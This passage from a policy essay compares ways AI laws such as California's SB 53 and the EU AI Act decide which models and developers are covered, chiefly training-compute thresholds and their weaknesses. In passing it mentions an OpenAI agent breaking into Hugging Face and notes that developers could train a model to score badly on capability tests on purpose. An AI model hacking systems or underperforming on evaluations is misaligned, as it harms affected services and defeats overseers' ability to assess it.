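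| Interpretive committee | Often a few months | Experts, with little public attention | Constantly, since members may work for affected firms |
| Indexation | Automatic, usually yearly | Whoever chose the formula | Mostly before the law passes |
| Expiry date | Fixed in advance | Elected legislators, who must vote again | Most intensely near the deadline |

Indexing a threshold works well for gradual change. Since 2005, the United States has tied the deal size at which companies must report a planned merger to the growth of the economy, and the basic threshold rose from $50 million to $126.4 million by 2025 without a new vote. A drafter could similarly index a compute threshold to the price of computing. But the formula would keep raising the threshold even if training compute became a poor indicator of a model's capabilities.

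Interpretive committees work quickly but can create lasting problems. In 1990, FASB's committee for urgent questions discussed certain leases, and the 3% convention that Enron later relied on grew out of that discussion. Accountants then applied the figure to all kinds of entities, and it lasted until after Enron collapsed.

An expiry date forces legislators to revisit a law, but it doesn't ensure that they review it carefully. The federal program that backs insurance against terrorism expired at the end of 2014 because Congress had not agreed on a renewal. Congress revived it in January 2015, in a bill that also loosened a rule on derivatives. If an AI transparency law had an expiry date, companies that disliked it would only need to delay its renewal until it expired.

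Giving a decision to independent experts doesn't remove the politics either. In 1993, FASB proposed that companies count the stock options they gave employees as an expense. The Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution against the idea, and FASB settled for having companies disclose the cost in a footnote. It did not require the expense until 2004.

### The European Commission's unused power

The AI Act gives the Commission a delegated power to change certain details of the law without a new statute. The Commission can amend the compute threshold for models with systemic risk and add other benchmarks and indicators to keep up with better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The European Parliament and the national governments then have three months to object to a change, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the power, which was first granted for five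 years from August 2024.

The Commission does not appear to have used this power to change the threshold, which was still 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Changing it is less urgent than it would be for an American state, because the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and a provider whose model is above it can argue that the model should not be classified that way.

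The Commission's power is well suited to correcting drift. It would help somewhat with a failing proxy, because the Commission could add indicators, but it probably does not allow the Commission to remove compute from the Act altogether. That would take an ordinary amendment. The lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP is easier to change because the Commission can rewrite its own guidelines, although the courts don't have to follow them.

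### How California's attorney general lost a similar power

An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in July 2025 that this would keep the law responsive to new technology. The power was removed by September, and the committee's next analysis, *SB 53* (2025), listed the removal among several changes made "to address opposition concerns." The same amendments dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

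The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill at the time, and three other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic supported it. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the law's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

There is also a reasonable argument for the change, which is that the attorney general enforces the law and, under the July version, would have helped decide whom the state could sue. The European Commission has a similar combination of powers, but Parliament and the national governments can block its amendments. California's legislators could have added a similar veto or given the power to make revisions to a different office, but they kept the decision for themselves and asked for advice.

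The advice comes from the state's Department of Technology, which must review each year how the law defines a frontier model and the two classes of developer, and recommend any changes needed to reflect new technology, research or accepted standards. The legislature doesn't have to respond. But in a finding reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

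The department's first report is due by January 1, 2027. As of August 2026, nothing had been filed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the register of reports that agencies owe the legislature. The department invited public comments but would review only those it received before June 1, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face the following month. Officials can still consider that incident, but it happened too late to inform the public comments they agreed to review.

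### California's November 2026 recommendations

The first official proposals to revise SB 53 came out before that report was due, through an executive order. Governor Newsom signed the order on September 18, asking for recommendations on independent audits, incident reporting and an emergency shutoff for AI models. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) pointed out that the order did not require a shutoff. The Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology, wrote the recommendations with advice from four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. Newsom released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. It took two months, while SB 53 sets a yearly cycle, which suggests that a governor who wants quick advice can get it without a statutory review. The yearly report still offers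 some protection, because a less interested governor might never ask for advice.

The main proposal on definitions would count a company that invests heavily in AI research and development as a large frontier developer whatever its revenue, according to AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies and supports the change. At present, a company could raise billions of dollars from investors, train a model with more than 10^26 operations and avoid most of SB 53's duties because it had sold very little. The change would fix a weakness in using revenue as a proxy, since no revenue threshold would reliably catch a company with almost no sales. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, also praised the report for addressing the scope of existing state laws. Both statements appear in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026).

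The rest of the report covers much more than definitions. Independent organizations would check compliance with the proposed state safety standards during training and development as well as after release. The Governor of California describes these standards as applying to all AI companies. If legislators took that literally, they would need a much broader coverage test than SB 53's, or none at all. Companies would also have to report more kinds of incident and prepare verified plans for an emergency shutdown.

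The report also proposes giving the state a power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The state could use this power only once such work created a material risk of catastrophe. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page that calls for a cap now, quotes the report as saying, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." In 2025, legislators refused to let an official change a definition. This proposal would have them trust officials with a much larger decision, under a principle that nobody has yet interpreted.

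Supporters include AVERI, the Secure AI Project and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who noted that the report leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the independent organizations. The governor's office collected these statements, so they are a poor measure of overall opinion. AI Special Session objects that the plan is too slow. Moses, writing the day before the release in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), expected AI companies to resist any shutdown power and the federal government to resist any binding requirement. But the industry may be less united than it was in 2025. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face incident (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

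The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature passes a bill. Newsom leaves office in January, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on safety standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. His list does not include the definitions. Legislators could easily leave them out of a bill that has to settle more dramatic questions, although Ziosi and colleagues count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

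Changing the definitions through legislation also takes time. Moses explains that California bills usually take effect the following January. If legislators changed the definitions in 2027 without an urgency clause, the new wording would apply from January 2028, 19 months after the Department of Technology stopped taking comments. An urgency clause would let the bill take effect sooner, but it requires a two-thirds vote. Washenko (2026) reported on December 7, in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, that the Assure Act would put outside auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

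## Training compute as the test of which models are covered

California's legislature reserved for itself the power to change SB 53's compute threshold. The threshold determines which models the law covers, and it depends more directly on how developers train models than any other part of the law does.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers wanted to identify the models most likely to be dangerous, preferably before release. Nobody can measure danger that early, so they needed a proxy. Researchers had found that models pretrained with more compute had lower loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. These relationships, called scaling laws, were surprisingly regular, and models with lower loss were usually better at other tasks too.

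*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) adds several practical reasons for using compute. A developer can estimate it before training starts and calculate it easily afterwards. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without learning how the model works. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small developers. A study for the European Commission's research service, also titled *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), cites an estimate that 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million. At the same prices, reaching California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million.

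Coverage could instead depend on tests of what a model can do, but a developer can run those tests only after training the model, and can train or prompt it to score badly on purpose.

### Working out the total

Researchers usually write the rule of thumb for pretraining compute as C = 6ND, where N stands for weights and D for training tokens. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion weights on 40 trillion tokens:

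6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is just under California's threshold. SB 53 also counts later training, so if reinforcement learning adds 5%, the total rises to about 1.01 × 10^26, just over the threshold.

The formula is an approximation. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues call the difference small, which is true for most purposes, but an error of the same size would put the model in the example over the threshold before any reinforcement learning.

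A developer can also start from the hardware:

C = chips × peak speed × training time × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves, typically between 20% and 60% for large models. Suppose the developer used 50,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second for about 56 days. At 40% utilization, the total is again 9.6 × 10^25. At 42%, it is 1.01 × 10^26. The two methods usually agree roughly, but they can differ by up to a factor of two, and SB 53 doesn't specify which one to use. A developer near the threshold therefore has some choice about which side it is on.

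The example also weakens the claim that developers know the total in advance. Erben and colleagues think a developer can be confident about its compute in the last two weeks before pretraining, which takes two to six months. But in the example, pretraining alone doesn't cross the threshold. Whether the model crosses it depends on how much reinforcement learning the developer does afterwards, and the developer may not decide that until it sees early results. If developers move to continuous training, there may be no single point when they commit to a total.

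### What each law counts

The EU's AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training. Under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, this includes compute used for methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's 2025 guidelines take the same approach, and accept an estimate if the provider believes it is accurate to within 30%. That allowance is sensible given how rough the estimation methods are, but it is six times the amount that reinforcement learning added in the example.

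SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. It includes both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer can't avoid coverage by changing the number format. It doesn't mention synthetic data. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition.

| Use of compute | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Proposal by Erben and colleagues |
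|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts | Not mentioned | Doesn't count if the data is reusable |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Left open |
| Running the model after release | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

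Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can change whether a model is covered. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for training and another 2 × 10^25 to generate training text, the total under the European rules is 1.1 × 10^26. Under California's law it is probably 9 × 10^25, which is too low for the model to be covered.

Erben and colleagues would still leave most synthetic data out. One reason is that a developer may have a model write 100 answers and keep only the best, and it is unclear whether the other 99 should count. They also think counting synthetic data could be unfair, because two developers could train identical models on identical text and end up with different totals if one generated the text and the other bought it. These are good objections, but leaving synthetic data out gives developers a reason to move work from training into data generation.

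Another gap is the compute used to build reward models, which grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI points out that building one can involve generating millions of responses, and that compute rules generally don't count this work. The European wording may be broad enough to include it, but the Californian wording probably isn't.

The laws also differ on modified models. The reinforcement learning that transformed DeepSeek's R1-Zero took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. A company that did the same to another developer's model wouldn't take on a provider's duties, because it would stay below the Commission's cut-off of one-third of the original model's training compute. SB 53 has no such cut-off. Read literally, it might count all the compute from the original training run as the startup's when a startup fine-tunes a large open model, though low revenue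 would exempt the startup from most of the duties.

### How capability came apart from compute

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching the performance of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 FLOP about 27 months later.

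That estimate is now out of date, and the newer evidence is less direct. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Loss can fall because of better methods or more compute, so this isn't a measure of efficiency. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that measures of capability did not speed up as much. One of the few figures for efficiency itself is an informed guess by Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that methods new in 2026 are worth about three times as much compute.

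Reinforcement learning separates compute from capability in a different way. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. So if two models have the same loss but different abilities, the difference must come largely from what the developer did after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored only 137. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic compiled these scores under varying test conditions, so small differences may not mean much, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is harder to dismiss.

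These comparisons alone don't discredit the legal thresholds, because the thresholds count compute used for reinforcement learning. But a large gain in capability can take little compute, which is a problem for the laws. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1 had used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Epoch AI's later article *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than its predecessor because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A threshold between the two models' training compute would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

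Compute can also overstate what a model can do. Ord (2025) reports in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that xAI used roughly 10^26 FLOP on post-training for Grok 4 without improving its performance much. That post-training alone would nearly reach California's threshold.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining. This was reasonable in 2024, when fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. The advice no longer works well, because the model in the worked example would stay below 10^26 however much reinforcement learning the developer did. Lorica also notes Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems.

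Inference compute can partly substitute for training compute. Ord cites a 2023 estimate that multiplying the compute used on a task by ten improves performance about as much as multiplying pretraining compute by three to ten. By this estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much inference compute. The estimate predates reasoning models, so the current ratio could be quite different. The gains also tend to level off after inference compute has increased by a few factors of ten, although developers have been raising that limit.

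The extra compute this substitution requires depends on how much people use the model. Suppose a developer cuts training from 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to 5 × 10^25 by using fewer tokens, and makes up for it with ten times as much inference. If an ordinary answer takes 10^15 FLOP, each answer now takes an extra 9 × 10^15. After about 11 billion answers, the extra inference has used the 10^26 FLOP the developer saved in training. A popular chatbot could reach that number quickly, so avoiding the law this way would soon take more compute than it saved. Someone who needed the model for only a few difficult tasks, such as planning a cyberattack, would use very little extra compute.

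Distillation creates a gap in coverage that depends on who trained the teacher. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large model and 3 × 10^25 to train a smaller one that learns from it. SB 53 covers the developer because of the large model, but the smaller one is not a frontier model, even if most customers use it. If a second company distils the same teacher through its public outputs and never trains a larger model, the law doesn't cover that company. Adding the teacher's compute to the student's total would close this gap, but a company that learned from a rival's model would rarely know how much compute the rival used.

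### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. These included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities and some that used far less compute. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported the statement, and Radar Digital attributes the same point to the article Kaplan published that day. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training.

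This is the strongest evidence so far that the American threshold misses models it was meant to cover. SB 53 requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so it doesn't require one for a Claude model below the threshold, however capable the model is. Anthropic may still publish the same information voluntarily. McCandlish also blamed reliance on the threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, although SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident might have excluded it anyway.

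McCandlish did not name the models below the line or give a figure for any of them. Because the statement is only about "most" models, Anthropic's strongest could still be above the line, as Nesov points out about Mythos and Fable. The law's failure would then be less serious, because the law would still cover the models most likely to be dangerous. It is also unclear whether the totals include the compute used for synthetic data, or for training any larger model from which a released one was distilled. A Claude model might be below 10^26 by California's method and above it by Europe's.

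The disclosure also provides little information about other companies. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals but has no access to their figures, which developers generally keep secret for competitive reasons. Anthropic has an interest in looking efficient, but it now favors a threshold of 10^25, which would bring more of its own models under the law. The statement is therefore hard to explain as an attempt to escape regulation.

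### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for finding models that deserve a closer look, not as a measure of risk. They argue that exceeding the threshold should lead to a notification, tests and a risk assessment, and that the results should determine which precautions the developer must take. They also think most AI regulation should not depend on compute. Heim later made a similar case with researchers at the Institute for Law and AI.

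Using training compute only as a filter answers the common objection that a large model may be harmless. If the filter catches too many models, someone spends some time examining them unnecessarily but can release them from further duties. This defense works less well for models the filter misses, because nobody is required to examine them. McCandlish's disclosure is about such models.

If a compute threshold misses a model that should be covered, the omission matters less when the law has another way to cover it. Erben and colleagues rely on this point in their reply to Sara Hooker, a researcher who had argued that small models increasingly outperform larger ones. They cite the European Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 has no equivalent power. Under that law, a model can become a frontier model only by passing the compute threshold, so the threshold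 alone determines which models qualify, when it should serve only as an initial filter.

Expert advice on this subject can also become outdated quickly. In 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 so that the AI Office could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That was reasonable, because the office had few staff and some forecasts had many hundreds of models passing 10^25 by August 2026. But if the EU had taken the advice, most of the Claude models released in 2026 might have fallen below its threshold too.

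The same study named two developments that would undermine compute thresholds. First, developers might greatly improve existing models with post-training that uses little compute, which would "invalidate compute-based governance entirely". The study found no sign of this at the time, but the scores for GPT-4o and o3 suggest that it has since happened at least in part. Second, algorithms might improve faster than training runs grew. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress in AI to better algorithms.

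Updating the threshold is hard because cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, while better training methods are a reason to lower it, since they let very capable models stay below it. Indexing the threshold to the price of computing would raise it as chips get cheaper, leaving even more of these models below it.

Compute still has some value as a proxy. McCandlish says it remains essential to AI research, and Ord expects the most capable models to keep using a lot of it, since large models also benefit from extra inference. A project with a very small budget is unlikely to produce a frontier model, so a compute threshold can still exclude the great majority of AI projects, but it is much less reliable at telling the leading models apart.

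### Checking a declared total

A developer could misreport its compute or fail to mention a training run at all. Erben and colleagues consider both.

To check a declared total, a regulator could ask for one estimate based on the model's size and training data and another based on the hardware, then compare both with the electricity the developer used. This could catch a developer that reports a tenth of its real compute, because a tenfold disagreement would be strong evidence that something was wrong. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so the check would miss a developer that reports 9.6 × 10^25 instead of 1.01 × 10^26. The developer also supplies all the figures, so it could make up a consistent set.

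Cloud companies offer a more independent check. Their billing records already show how many chips each customer uses and for how long. But about 75% of data centers are outside Europe, and the AI Office may have no power to demand records from them. A developer could also split its training among several cloud companies or use its own data centers.

Finding a training run that nobody declared is harder. Regulators could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must do under anti-money-laundering laws. They could keep a map of large computing clusters, using public announcements, chip sales and satellite images. Employees could report violations if the law protected them. Researchers have proposed chips that would record their own use for inspectors, but this technology isn't ready and would need many governments and chipmakers to cooperate.

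Erben and colleagues also suggest that the regulator could investigate a model that performs much better than expected from its declared compute. Anthropic's disclosure casts doubt on this method. According to McCandlish, outsiders have generally overestimated how much compute the company uses. Nesov, for example, had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for one group of Claude models and now thinks they probably took less than 10^26. A regulator using the same reasoning might have suspected Anthropic of under-reporting when it had only become more efficient.

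The EU is better placed than California to make these checks. Every provider of a general-purpose model, even one trained with less than 10^25 operations, must document the model's training compute and give the figure to the AI Office on request. SB 53 doesn't require developers to state their compute, so a company that thinks it is below the threshold can file nothing, and the state would need some other reason to suspect that it is covered. The attorney general could then demand the records, but would still have to decide how to count the compute.

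### How easy the line is to avoid

The accounting cases suggested that a threshold is easy to avoid when the company controls the quantity, small changes sacrifice little and nobody else can measure the result. All three conditions hold for a model trained with close to 10^26 operations. The developer decides how long to train and, within limits, how to estimate the total. To bring the model in the worked example back under the threshold, it could drop about 330 billion of the 40 trillion training tokens, less than 1%, and the model would be almost exactly as capable. Outsiders would have little chance of noticing. For such a model, the threshold is about as easy to avoid as the old 90% test for leases.

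Heim and Koessler nevertheless describe compute as difficult to circumvent, because a developer that uses less of it will generally get a worse model. They are right about models well above the threshold. A developer planning to use 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have to give up two-thirds of its compute to get down to 10^26. But this protection depends on training methods staying the same. If Nesov's guess is right, methods new in 2026 would let a developer use about 10^26 FLOP to build a model that used to take 3 × 10^26.

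No public evidence shows that any developer has deliberately kept a model under 10^26 operations to avoid the law. Anthropic says its models are below that threshold because it has become better at training them. That makes the problem harder to fix than deliberate avoidance, since a rule against evasion wouldn't apply to a developer whose models fall below the threshold because its training has improved.

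## Other ways to decide who is covered

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law) lists the criteria that California's Department of Technology must use in its annual review of SB 53's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell, before training or releasing a model, whether the law will cover them. It must also prefer tests that are simple to apply and that outsiders can check. The accounting cases suggest two more criteria: whether a test survives changes in training methods, and how easily a company can avoid it.

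The same section says the definitions should cover models and developers "at the frontier", with the heaviest duties for "well-resourced" developers. Training compute and revenue are only proxies for these qualities, and some other tests match them more closely.

### The developer's size or spending

An entity test covers a company based on a feature of the company itself, such as its revenue or research budget. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for this approach. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Spending counts only if the research is aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, so a carmaker's spending on self-driving software probably wouldn't count.

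Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A drug changes little after it leaves the factory, so American law regulates each drug. A bank's products change constantly, and a failure inside the bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so much of financial law applies to the bank as a whole. If an AI developer lets a foreign government steal a powerful training method, the danger doesn't come from any one of its models. Hundreds of small models working together may also be as dangerous as one large model, even if none of them crosses a compute threshold.

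A spending test still works well after most changes in training method, because a dollar spent on reinforcement learning counts the same as a dollar spent on pretraining. Nobody has to decide whether to include a failed training run, or whether some of an AI system's compute should count toward a model it designed, another question that Ball and Ramakrishnan raise about compute thresholds. Companies also plan their budgets ahead, so they usually know early whether the law will apply.

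Outsiders would find the spending harder to check. Public companies report what they spend on research, but they rarely separate out AI, and private companies may publish nothing. The total also depends on how a company divides its costs. Suppose a developer pays its researchers $300 million a year and spends $1.2 billion on chips that it uses both for research and for serving customers. If it assigns 60% of the chip costs to research, its research spending is $1.02 billion. If it assigns 55%, the total is $960 million, which is below the $1 billion threshold, and the law doesn't apply. Shifting costs this way only helps a company near the threshold, and the largest developers spend many times that amount. The law would also have to count cloud credits that an investor provides instead of cash.

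A developer might instead split its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law can already treat companies under common control as one, and that any attempt to do this would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers. Britain's deadlocked joint ventures are a reason to doubt that legal definitions of control will be enough. But few people were watching those ventures, and hiding who was behind a leading AI model would be much harder.

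The most serious objection to a spending test is that it misses efficient newcomers. Bommasani and colleagues advised California against general thresholds based on the developer, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. A lower threshold would catch more such companies. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute test and would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. But a spending threshold low enough to catch a dangerous model that is cheap to build would also catch a great many harmless ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that an entity test won't be enough if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the leading companies, but they think the leaders would still need their own rules.

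### Measured capability

A capability test covers models that perform above a certain level on chosen tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Schuett and colleagues describe compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Measuring capability directly therefore removes one source of error.

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* proposes that Congress have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that evaluates AI models, write the legal definition of frontier AI. The office would base the definition on abilities relevant to catastrophic risk and update it regularly. One reason for this approach is that a fixed compute threshold will eventually cover too many models. The article cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and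 more than 200 by 2030. Most of those models may by then be far behind the frontier.

In principle, a capability test still works after all five changes in method, because it measures what a model can do regardless of how the developer built it. For example, a cut-off of 145 on the capability index that Lorica reported would have covered OpenAI's o3 but not GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss.

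The score depends on how much inference compute the testers allow and which tools they let the model use. A model might cross the threshold only when it is given more of these. The results also come late. Dangerous abilities may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure, and the developer should already have protected the model from theft by then.

Developers could also game the tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company will have a reason not to look. Outside testers with full access to the model and private test questions would make it harder for companies to avoid a finding by not looking or by training the model to score badly, but there are not yet enough such testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes an OpenAI policy proposal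 for setting out in detail how federal law would override state law while giving much less detail on how to measure models, where to set the thresholds or who would do the assessing.

Another common objection is that tests saturate, meaning that so many models score near the top that the test can't tell them apart. A saturated test is useless for a law that aims to cover only the few most capable models. But it still works for a law that aims to cover every model that can help someone make a biological weapon. If every new model passes the test, the law has to cover them all, even if that is more models than its drafters expected.

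Capability tests may be better suited to deciding what a developer must do once the law covers it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) recommends using capability thresholds to signal that a model needs additional safety measures. A late or disputed test result does less harm once a developer is covered, because the developer already has to keep records and answer the regulator's questions.

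### Rank

A rank test covers a set number of developers, such as the five with the most capable models. California may soon debate one. On December 7, 2026, State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would limit how much computing power the largest developers can use on AI that builds more capable successors. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest but didn't name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

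A rule that covers the five top-ranked developers keeps the number of covered companies fixed, whereas a threshold of 10^26 FLOP might cover three one year and thirty a few years later. A fixed number makes it easier for a small state office to plan its staffing.

But someone still has to choose what to rank developers by, and most of the options, such as compute or test scores, cause problems elsewhere. "Moving fastest" is an especially odd choice for a general transparency law. Suppose one developer's best model goes from 150 to 155 on a capability index in a year, and another's goes from 110 to 130. The second developer is moving four times as fast, but the first has the more dangerous model. Speed makes more sense in Becker's bill, which is mainly about the pace of self-improvement. A later article, Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills*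 (2026), says the bill targets the largest and most advanced systems at any given time, which is a different test.

A company also can't work out its own rank in advance, because its rank depends on rivals' secret figures. A company near the cut-off could delay a release until after the ranking date, much as Lehman made its balance sheet look healthier at the end of each quarter. A legislature could make such delays less useful by keeping a developer on the list for two or three years after it drops out of the top five. A clear leader would have to give up its lead to get off the list.

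The number in a top-five rule is hard to defend. If six developers have equally dangerous models, the rule leaves one out for no good reason. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by defining systemic risk in comparison with the most advanced models, without fixing how many can qualify. The Center for Data Innovation points out that this definition changes as the most advanced models improve. An official must still decide how close to them a model has to be to qualify.

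### Designation by an official

Under a designation test, an official names the models or companies that the law covers, usually after considering a list of criteria. The European Commission can do this for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria:

- the number of weights
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or signs of it such as cost and energy use
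- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- test results, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users.

The first three criteria describe a model mainly by how its developer trained it, so they could lose much of their meaning as training methods change. The others would still make sense if pretraining disappeared. The Commission can also update the list, and its panel of independent experts can alert it to models it has overlooked.

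Designation is hard to avoid because there is no fixed threshold to stay just below. For the same reason, a developer can't be certain in advance that it won't be designated. Guidance and published decisions would help, and a right of appeal also helps. In the EU, a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but no sooner than six months after it is made.

The usual objection to official discretion is that it invites political influence, and American financial regulation partly supports this objection. After the 2008 crisis, Congress let a council of regulators designate financial companies other than banks whose failure could endanger the economy. The council designated four companies in 2013 and 2014, including the insurers AIG and MetLife. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge struck down its designation, partly because the council had not considered what it would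 cost the company. The government appealed but dropped the case in 2018, under a new president. By the end of that year, the council had released the other three, leaving no companies designated under this power.

GE Capital, one of the four, won its release by selling most of its business, which made it much less of a threat to the financial system. The other releases weren't necessarily political either, since companies and their risks change. But the episode suggests that a law shouldn't depend entirely on designation, because a government that dislikes the law can stop applying it without asking the legislature to repeal it. In the EU, the 10^25 threshold would still cover models even if the Commission never designated one. The Commission mainly uses designation to add models that the threshold misses, which is a safer use of the power.

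### Anthropic's combination

Lawmakers can also combine several tests. SB 53 applies most of its duties only to developers with both a large model and high revenue. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the aim was to reach the largest developers and the riskiest models while sparing smaller companies.

Anthropic (2026) proposed a different combination in June, in a policy framework written mainly for the US federal government. It would cover a developer if

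training compute > 10^25 FLOP **and** (AI revenue > $500 million **or** AI research spending > $1 billion)

The revenue and spending figures are yearly, and the revenue threshold would rise with inflation. Suppose a company with $50 million in revenue raises enough money to spend $2 billion on research, and trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic's test would cover the company, but SB 53 would not, because its compute and revenue are both below the law's thresholds. Neither would cover a startup that uses the same amount of compute but has $80 million in revenue and a research budget of $200 million.

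On its own, a compute threshold of 10^25 would put heavy duties on many small developers. The financial conditions make this lower threshold practical by exempting those developers. The compute threshold then mainly excludes companies that spend heavily on AI without training large general-purpose models.

The lower threshold may not last long, though. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to a third each year, roughly what Nesov guessed for 2026, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP now will take 10^25 in about two years. Anthropic expects some such decline and suggests a capability threshold may eventually make sense. It also wants an agency to review the coverage criteria at least once a year, with safeguards against too much discretion.

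The "and" in Anthropic's test is a weakness because a developer can escape the test by staying below 10^25, however much it earns or spends. If "or" joined all the conditions, a developer would have to get below every threshold, but the law would also cover many companies that pose little danger. Anthropic's use of "or" between revenue and spending helps, since a large developer would find it hard to reduce both. The revenue test would still cause some arguments because Anthropic would count only revenue from AI, whereas SB 53 counts all of a company's revenue. A company that sells office software with an AI assistant would have to decide how much of the price is for the assistant.

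### Comparing the tests

| Test | Can a developer know in advance? | Is it simple? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it survive changes in method? | What does avoidance cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
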